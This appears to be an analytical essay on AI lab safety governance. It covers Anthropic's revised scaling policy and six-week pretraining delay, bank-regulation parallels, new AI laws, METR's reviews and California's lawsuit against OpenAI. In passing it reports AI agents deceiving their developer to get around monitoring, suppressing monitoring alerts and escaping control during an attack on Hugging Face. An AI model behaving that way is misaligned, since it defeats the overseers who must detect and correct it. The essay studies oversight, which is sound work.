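Under Anthropic's new policy, outsiders learn more about the company's reasoning, but its safety staff have lost a rule they could cite. Someone who wanted to stop a training run could previously argue that a required safeguard was missing. Now they have to persuade the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer that the risks outweigh the benefits, which is much harder when a rival is about to launch.

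In a statement to Business Insider, quoted by Firstpost, Anthropic attributed the change to "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. An executive told TIME that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. In the policy, Anthropic argues that if careful labs pause and others don't, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". It adds that this hasn't happened yet but is likely enough to prepare for.

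Anthropic also argued that, in its experience, listing the exact controls a future model would need was "overly rigid". Holden Karnofsky, who joined the company after it made the original commitments, advocated the change and thought making specific promises had been a mistake, according to *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post by Zvi Mowshowitz.

The argument that a list of controls is too rigid supports requiring a safety case instead, but a company can do that and still promise to pause if the case fails. Only the argument about competition supports dropping the promise to pause.

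In the same post, Mowshowitz wrote that Anthropic was "basically giving up on hard commitments" and would now rely on arguments that it considered reasonable. He gave the company credit for admitting this before it had to break a promise, writing that officially breaking the commitments now was "higher integrity than silently breaking them later".

Anthropic explained at length why it had loosened its unilateral promises, the main change in the revision, but it was less open about the other changes. Only nine of the 69 earlier commitments that Zhu traced survived without a material change. Even by the lenient standard, Anthropic did not acknowledge 27 of the revision's 86 material changes. One of these removed a commitment to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards. Anthropic publishes a marked-up copy of most revisions, but it did not publish one for this revision,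 its largest.

### A threshold met in November

The new policy had its first serious test nine months later. One of its thresholds concerns AI that automates AI research. Anthropic considers this threshold met if it observes or expects AI progress at twice the normal rate and automation is plausibly a large part of the reason.

Doubling the rate of progress is harder than it may sound. Suppose that more computing power and better methods each normally triple a lab's effective computing power in a year, so that together they multiply it by nine. At double the rate, the lab would make two years' progress in one, multiplying its effective computing power by 81 (9 × 9). Making researchers twice as productive wouldn't necessarily achieve this.

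On 10 November 2026, in an amended prospectus, Anthropic said it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company based this on how fast its research was moving overall and on the models it expected to build, not on observations of its current ones. A day earlier, the company had written that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, hadn't met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Both statements can be true, because one is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is heading.

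Anthropic may have been late to recognise this. Five days before the announcement, the testing organisation METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's models as of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that the models had crossed the threshold by then.

Anthropic had revised the threshold on 8 July, a week before that date. It explained that it wouldn't count the threshold as met if AI was speeding up research but overall progress stayed steady because other sources of progress had slowed. This may be sensible, because the threshold is meant to detect a runaway acceleration, but it also narrowed the rule just as the company was approaching the threshold. Anthropic did list this change, unlike many of those in version 3, and published a marked-up copy. Four months later, just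 before its shares went on sale, it declared the threshold met, so any delay the revision caused was short.

Meeting the threshold didn't require Anthropic to stop anything. Its own plan calls for ambitious security research, monitoring of all important internal AI development, systematic checks of how its models behave, better testing of its safeguards, and risk reports with outside review. It had already finished some of this work. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, in October it completed a goal on finding ways around its chemical and biological weapons filters, almost three months early.

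The industry recommendations for the same threshold are much stricter. A developer should make a strong argument that neither a team backed by a leading state nor any insider, including the chief executive, could use or steal its models to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic recommends this standard but doesn't promise to meet it alone. OpenAI and Google are close behind, so it would also be hard to argue that Anthropic had the clear lead that would oblige it to wait.

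Anthropic nevertheless chose to delay pretraining by six weeks. Amodei wrote that the company had decided it needed "a higher standard of alignment and security than we had at that time" (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). He said that no safety incident had prompted the delay, and that six weeks was very substantial in a race where leading American labs are rarely more than a few months apart.

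Anthropic delayed because its safeguards weren't ready, which is close to what its old policy would have required. But the company now decides for itself how long to wait and when it has done enough. Amodei has said the delay could last longer if progress by January is unsatisfactory. If a rival launches a much better model before then, no rule in the new policy would stop him from deciding that progress has been satisfactory.

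*Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company also moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others. These transfers may be a bigger commercial sacrifice than the delay, because those people would otherwise be building models. Investors didn't seem to mind, as Anthropic's shares rose about 7 per cent when the market opened after the announcement, although rumours of a breakthrough in breaking encryption were also circulating that weekend.

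Anthropic waits 14 days before it uses a new model to build the next one. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days for much more powerful models, and the difference gives a rough idea of how much less a lab will do alone. He hopes to formalise these voluntary steps over time, but on 2 December Anthropic still listed the July version of its policy as current.

Critics disagree about the value of the delay. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, calls Amodei's essay a step in the right direction but thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so he expects such a slowdown to require an international deal. He agrees with Anthropic that one company can't solve the problem, but wants AI research to pause as soon as possible while governments negotiate.

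Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objected that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing against its own interests and sometimes doesn't. A written promise makes this behaviour easier to predict. If a company has promised to wait, rivals can plan around that and staff can hold it to its word. The November delay gives rivals and staff some reason to expect another, but they have no rule to appeal to.

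### Learning or retreat?

Banks also change limits that get in their way, as Lehman Brothers did when it raised its risk limit in 2007. But changing a limit can be right. A bank with more capital or a better estimate of its losses may be able to carry more risk safely, and a lab may find that one of its safety rules wastes time.

One change in Anthropic's 2024 revision was plausibly a case of learning from experience. The company raised the maximum time between full rounds of testing from three months to six because it had found that the shorter schedule led staff to test often instead of testing well. This would probably count as a weakening under Zhu's definition. The change was an improvement if the tests got better afterwards, which outsiders could check.

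A company that expects to break a rule can avoid looking bad by changing it a few months before it starts to bind. The timing of a change is therefore a less reliable guide than it seems to whether a commitment survived competition. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause before it had to pause, so nobody can say that it broke the promise. It did so because it expected that keeping the promise might become too burdensome. A bank might raise a limit before a big deal for the same reason.

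One way to judge a change to a safety commitment is to ask whether the lab would still have reason to make it if it had no rivals. It would still have reason to improve its testing, or to replace a rigid list of controls with a safety case. But by Anthropic's own explanation, it dropped its commitment to pause because of competition, not because of new knowledge about the danger. That decision may still have been right, because stopping alone might have made things worse.

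It also matters who proposes a change to the rules. At a bank, the head of a trading desk can't approve a higher risk limit for that desk. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the framework, and the board approves them after consulting the trust. xAI's public record shows fewer checks than this, but Anthropic's chief executive also has the most reason to want a rule loosened or removed when a launch is due.

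A lab could make the difference easier to see by applying its old and new rules side by side for a year. When JPMorgan's new risk model halved the measured risk of its trades, running the old model alongside it would have shown that the trades themselves were no safer. A lab could report whether each new AI model would have passed the old rules, and explain any difference. Anthropic, for example, would say in January whether its 2025 policy would have allowed the next training run to begin.

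## Can outside enforcement make internal controls hold?

Supervisors back up a bank's internal controls by examining the bank, and they can fine it or restrict its business. AI labs in the United States answer mainly to disclosure laws, reviewers they have chosen themselves, and courts.

### The bank that wasn't allowed to grow

Wells Fargo, one of the largest American banks, gave its branch staff steep targets for selling extra accounts and cards to existing customers. Thousands of employees met the targets by opening accounts that customers hadn't asked for. In September 2016 the bank agreed to pay $185 million in penalties and said it had dismissed about 5,300 people over five years for doing this.

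An inquiry for the bank's independent directors, published in April 2017, found that the risk officer for the branch business reported to Carrie Tolstedt, who ran that business. The bank's chief risk officer had little authority over the branch business. Management had listed sales practices among the bank's notable risks since 2014, so the directors knew there was a problem, but they didn't know how large it was. In May 2015 management told the board's risk committee that 230 employees had been dismissed. The directors learned the full number of dismissals from the 2016 settlement.

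In February 2018 the Federal Reserve barred Wells Fargo from growing beyond its size at the end of 2017, about $1.95 trillion in assets, until it repaired its governance. The bank was also to replace four directors that year, according to the Fed announcement cited in a 2025 letter by House Financial Services Committee Democrats. According to Wells Fargo (2025), the bank had to make its board more effective, improve its company-wide programmes for compliance and operational risk, and pay for an outside review of the work before the cap could be lifted.

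Unlike a fine, a cap on assets costs a bank more each year it takes to repair its controls. If Wells Fargo's assets would otherwise have grown by 5 per cent a year and earned 1 per cent, the cap would cost it about $1 billion in profit in the first year and about $8 billion in the seventh. Executives who would normally resist spending on risk staff then have a commercial reason to approve it.

The Fed lifted the cap in June 2025, after studying the outside review and making its own assessment (Federal Reserve (2025)). It ended the rest of the order in March 2026, after a second outside review, and said the repairs had taken "nearly a decade" (Federal Reserve (2026)). Michael Barr, a Fed governor, credited management, the board and strict supervision, according to regreport.info's *Fed removes growth restriction on Wells Fargo* (2025). One case can't show how much each contributed, and Wells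 Fargo also changed its chief executive during those years. But the risk committee and chief risk officer the bank had before the scandal weren't enough.

### Supervisors can be slow too

The OCC, which supervises national banks, admitted in 2017 that its examiners had known in 2010 of 700 whistleblower complaints about Wells Fargo's sales practices and hadn't followed them up properly. The Los Angeles Times described the pressure on branch staff in 2013. The first large penalty came almost three years later, and the cap came more than four years after the article. The Fed was also slow to act on the weaknesses it found at Silicon Valley Bank.

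Supervisors may relax a restriction when the country needs what the company sells. In April 2020 the Fed let Wells Fargo exceed its asset cap to make emergency pandemic loans to small businesses. A government that relied on a lab's models for defence might also relax its restrictions on that lab.

For a lab, the closest equivalent to the Fed's cap on Wells Fargo's assets would be a limit on the computing power it could use to train new models until it had repaired its controls. It could keep selling its existing models. But Wells Fargo took more than seven years to satisfy the Fed, and the industry would release about 24 major models in that time at a rate of one every 110 days or so. Rivals would also gain while the lab was restricted, as other banks did while Wells Fargo was capped, so a supervisor would need authority over all the labs.

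### What the law requires of labs

The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that most AI risk management was still voluntary, although a few jurisdictions had begun to require some practices.

| Rule | In force | What it requires inside a lab | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | August 2025; fines from August 2026 | Named responsibility for managing, overseeing and checking risk | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, or €15 million if higher |
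| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | A published safety framework that the lab must follow; whistleblower protection | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | Due January 2027 | A published framework; incident reports within 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
| White House accord | September 2026 | Internal controls, audits and board oversight | None, because it is voluntary |

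The EU comes closest to requiring a governance structure. Its code of practice is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign has to show another way that it meets the AI Act. Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Under the code, a company must decide who is responsible for checking whether its risk processes work, and must report the results to its board or an equivalent body. Gomez and colleagues point out that the company may choose how to organise and staff that work.

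The code also describes an arrangement that would satisfy regulators. A board committee oversees risk, an executive who doesn't run research or product development monitors it, and an audit function checks both. This is the three lines model, and labs' own frameworks lack much of it. The arrangement wouldn't give the executive high pay or protection from dismissal.

Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand documents, test models, restrict them or withdraw them from the European market, and issue fines. A fine of three per cent of annual turnover would equal about 11 days' revenue, or nearly $1 billion at Anthropic's revenue rate in the first half of 2026.

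California's law mostly requires disclosure. A large developer must publish a safety framework, report serious incidents to the state (usually within 15 days), and send the state summaries of the risks from models used inside the company. But the developer must also follow its framework, so any voluntary promise it includes there becomes a legal duty. If the developer materially changes the framework, it has 30 days to publish the new version and explain why.

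That duty would correct some of the undisclosed changes that Zhu found, but it wouldn't stop a lab from weakening its promises openly. It also gives a lab a reason to promise less, because a lab can't break a commitment it never made. The maximum penalty is $1 million, which Anthropic took in about every 16 minutes in the first half of 2026. The publicity from a state lawsuit would probably hurt a lab more than the penalty.

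SB 53's whistleblower rules address warnings that don't reach a company's leaders, as happened at Credit Suisse. A lab can't punish safety staff for telling the authorities about a catastrophic danger. It must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, give anyone who uses it monthly updates on the lab's response, and brief its directors on the reports every quarter. A safety officer who fears dismissal could therefore raise a concern without going through her boss. The protection covers employees who assess or manage serious safety risks, so an engineer elsewhere in the company who notices a fault may not qualify. The law also can't help if the directors hear the warning and do nothing.

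The law's definition of an incident leaves another gap. Losing control of a model counts only if it causes death or injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring counts if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody, so OpenAI's duty to report it would have depended on whether the company judged that its agents' deception met that test.

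New York's act is similar, but creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services, which also supervises banks. The office will assess large developers and publish annual reports. The legislature first passed a bill that would also have banned releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the governor negotiated a version without that ban.

The federal government has relied on the White House accord. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up part of its terms as "police yourselves". President Trump also planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). The accord covers the right structures, but nobody can fine a company for ignoring it. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported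 that the White House was considering whether to make the accord binding.

Trump ordered the Justice Department in December 2025 to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order can't repeal a state law, but Congress can override one. If Congress turned the accord into law and overrode state AI laws at the same time, labs might have to appoint auditors, but their staff might lose California's whistleblower protection.

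### What METR saw at Anthropic

Outside reviewers can correct a different failure, in which management decides what the public learns about a danger. METR reviewed parts of Anthropic's risk reports several times in 2026, and its access grew.

In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report didn't adequately support its conclusion that models automating research posed very little risk of catastrophe. The report relied on a small staff survey and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed with the conclusion because of other evidence, and expected Anthropic to revise the report.

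Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report for their October review of a different section (*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but made no redactions.

By then a METR team was working at Anthropic with much deeper access. From 12 August to 29 October it studied internal data on benchmarks, training and staffing, and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they evaluate.

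METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR wouldn't have been surprised if the pace were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the acceleration.

The access also let METR compare Anthropic's public statements with its private ones. In August the company said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two and added that a higher figure was plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97. The public statement may have been accurate, but "about two" would have been more informative, and no one could have discovered this from the public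 report alone.

Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster. This makes sense if the aim is to slow the race, but it also suits a company that wants to keep its lead. METR could say where a redaction mattered to its conclusions but not what had been redacted.

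Bank examiners' findings are even more secret, since banks can't normally publish them. That secrecy does less harm because examiners can order a bank to change, whereas METR can publish its opinion but can't order changes. Anthropic could also decline individual requests for data, and no law required it to let METR in. METR's team was equivalent to about two and a half full-time people. The OCC had about 65 examiners at JPMorgan in 2012, and they still missed the danger in the London Whale's trades.

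One way to close the gap would be to give the full evidence to somebody with legal power. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) praises Anthropic for allowing the investigation but wants Congress to subpoena the unredacted report. He also quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who thought Anthropic had already crossed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration. Five days after METR's review, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold. The review may have prompted the announcement, but so may the company's legal duty to give investors an accurate prospectus.

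### California against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies and misled the public about its safeguards. It says OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The company had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

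Bonta relies on California's law against unfair business practices and on public nuisance, a legal claim against conduct that endangers a whole community. He wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and surrender any profits from the alleged violations. Like the Fed's order against Wells Fargo, such an order could go beyond a fine by requiring OpenAI to fix problems and keeping it under scrutiny until it did.

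The size of the fine would depend on how the court counts violations. Bonta is asking for $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If 80 incidents each counted as one violation, the fine would be $200,000 per defendant. But California courts have sometimes counted one violation for every person a company misled, and with a million misled users the fine would be $2.5 billion per defendant.

The suit's defendants include the OpenAI Foundation, whose safety committee can halt a release. The suit therefore gives the foundation a legal reason to use that power, and its directors may ask harder questions about the next test. They may also be more careful about what they put in writing.

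OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the suit appeared to single out the company over a challenge every major lab had identified, and pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published since the attack (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Bonta cited some of the company's own disclosures against it, including its report that agents used inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts. If disclosure leads to lawsuits, labs may publish less, which is a good reason to make incident reports compulsory.

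A lawsuit can also uncover evidence. The state alleges in its complaint that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages, though Pusateri said the company had engaged constructively. A judge can order a company to hand over documents and its executives to testify. The trial of Musk's lawsuit produced the only public evidence that OpenAI's safety committee had ever asked for a delay. But courts usually act after the harm is done, and a case can take years.

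Four days before Bonta sued, nonprofits including Public Citizen asked a San Francisco court to block further development of the most advanced models by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division, Claims Journal reported. Their suit quotes the companies' own leaders on the danger to humanity. An order against all five would restrain each lab's main rivals too, but it is much less likely than an order to fix a testing system. Unlike the attorney general, private plaintiffs under California's unfair practices law must show that they lost money or property.

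### When shareholders can sue

Anthropic's public listing gave investors a legal right that the general public doesn't have. Under federal securities law, people who bought shares in the offering can sue if the prospectus misstated or left out a fact that mattered to investors. They don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive them. Directors are also personally liable unless they investigated with reasonable care.

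Anthropic sold about $93.5 billion of shares. If the price fell by 10% because the company had hidden a serious safety problem, buyers could claim up to about $9.4 billion, more than 9,000 times the maximum penalty for one violation of SB 53. The potential liability gives directors a strong reason to make sure they learn of worrying test results before they sign a document for investors.

But the law protects people who relied on the company's statements, and it measures their losses by the share price. A lab that says its next model might help someone build a weapon has told investors the truth and may still release the model. People the weapon harms can't sue under this law unless they own shares. Securities liability can therefore correct concealment, but it can't correct a lab's decision to accept a danger to outsiders.

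Delaware's courts also let shareholders sue directors who never tried to learn about their company's main safety risk. In 2015, contaminated ice cream from Blue Bell killed three people. The Delaware Supreme Court let a shareholder's case against the directors continue in 2019 because the board seemed to have no committee or regular process for hearing about food safety. A similar case against Boeing's directors over two fatal crashes was settled for $237.5 million.

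These cases give a lab's directors a reason to set up a safety committee and make sure it gets reports. They are less useful against a board that receives the reports, discusses them and goes ahead anyway, since the courts mostly punish bad faith rather than bad judgment. Insurers also paid the Boeing settlement, so the directors didn't bear the cost.

### Would insurance make labs more careful?

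Insurance can make a company careless, because someone else pays for its accidents. It can also make a company more careful if the insurer charges more for dangerous conduct, inspects the company, or refuses coverage. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) sets out when insurance is likely to make companies more careful overall. Trout works for an AI insurance company, which did not fund the research.

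In the earlier example, a release carried a 5 per cent chance of an accident that would cost the lab $1 billion and outsiders $20 billion. Delay would cost the lab $200 million because a rival was about to launch. Suppose the law makes the lab liable for the harm to outsiders, but the lab has only that $1 billion to lose. The table shows how compulsory insurance for that harm would change the lab's decision to release or delay, if the insurer charges a premium equal to the expected loss.

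| Insurance for harm to outsiders | Expected extra cost of releasing now | Lab's choice |
|---|---|---|
| None | $50 million | Release |
| $20 billion, with a lower premium if the lab waits | $1.05 billion | Delay |
| $1 billion, with a lower premium if the lab waits | $100 million | Release |
| $20 billion, with the same premium either way | $50 million | Release |

Insurance changes the lab's decision only if the cover is large and the premium depends on what the lab does. A flat premium, like the flat rate that American banks once paid for deposit insurance, does not rise when the insured takes more risk. If such a policy also covered the lab's own $1 billion loss, the lab would have no financial reason to wait, even without a rival.

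In this example, a company as large as Anthropic wouldn't need insurance. It could pay $20 billion itself, so legal liability alone should be enough reason for it to wait. Compulsory insurance matters more for smaller labs and for accidents too large for any lab to pay for.

Trout therefore argues for a narrow insurance requirement that covers catastrophes and leaves out routine faults, which customers and ordinary liability already discourage. It would forbid labs to insure themselves through companies they own and encourage the leading labs to form a mutual, an insurer owned by the companies it covers. Each lab would then help pay for the others' accidents, so it would have a reason to demand that they take care. Competing insurers, by contrast, may charge too little to win customers. Critics whom Trout cites have found some insurers doing this and others helping customers avoid liability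 through superficial compliance or by hiding information.

Premiums would be hard to set because there is no record of AI catastrophes to base them on. An insurer could still charge a lab less for having controls the insurer can check, such as a test environment with no route to the internet. It could also make access like METR's a condition of cover, and where insurance was compulsory, a lab couldn't refuse without giving up the release. No insurer could pay for a catastrophe as large as the ones lab leaders warn about, so labs would still have too little financial reason to prevent the worst ones.
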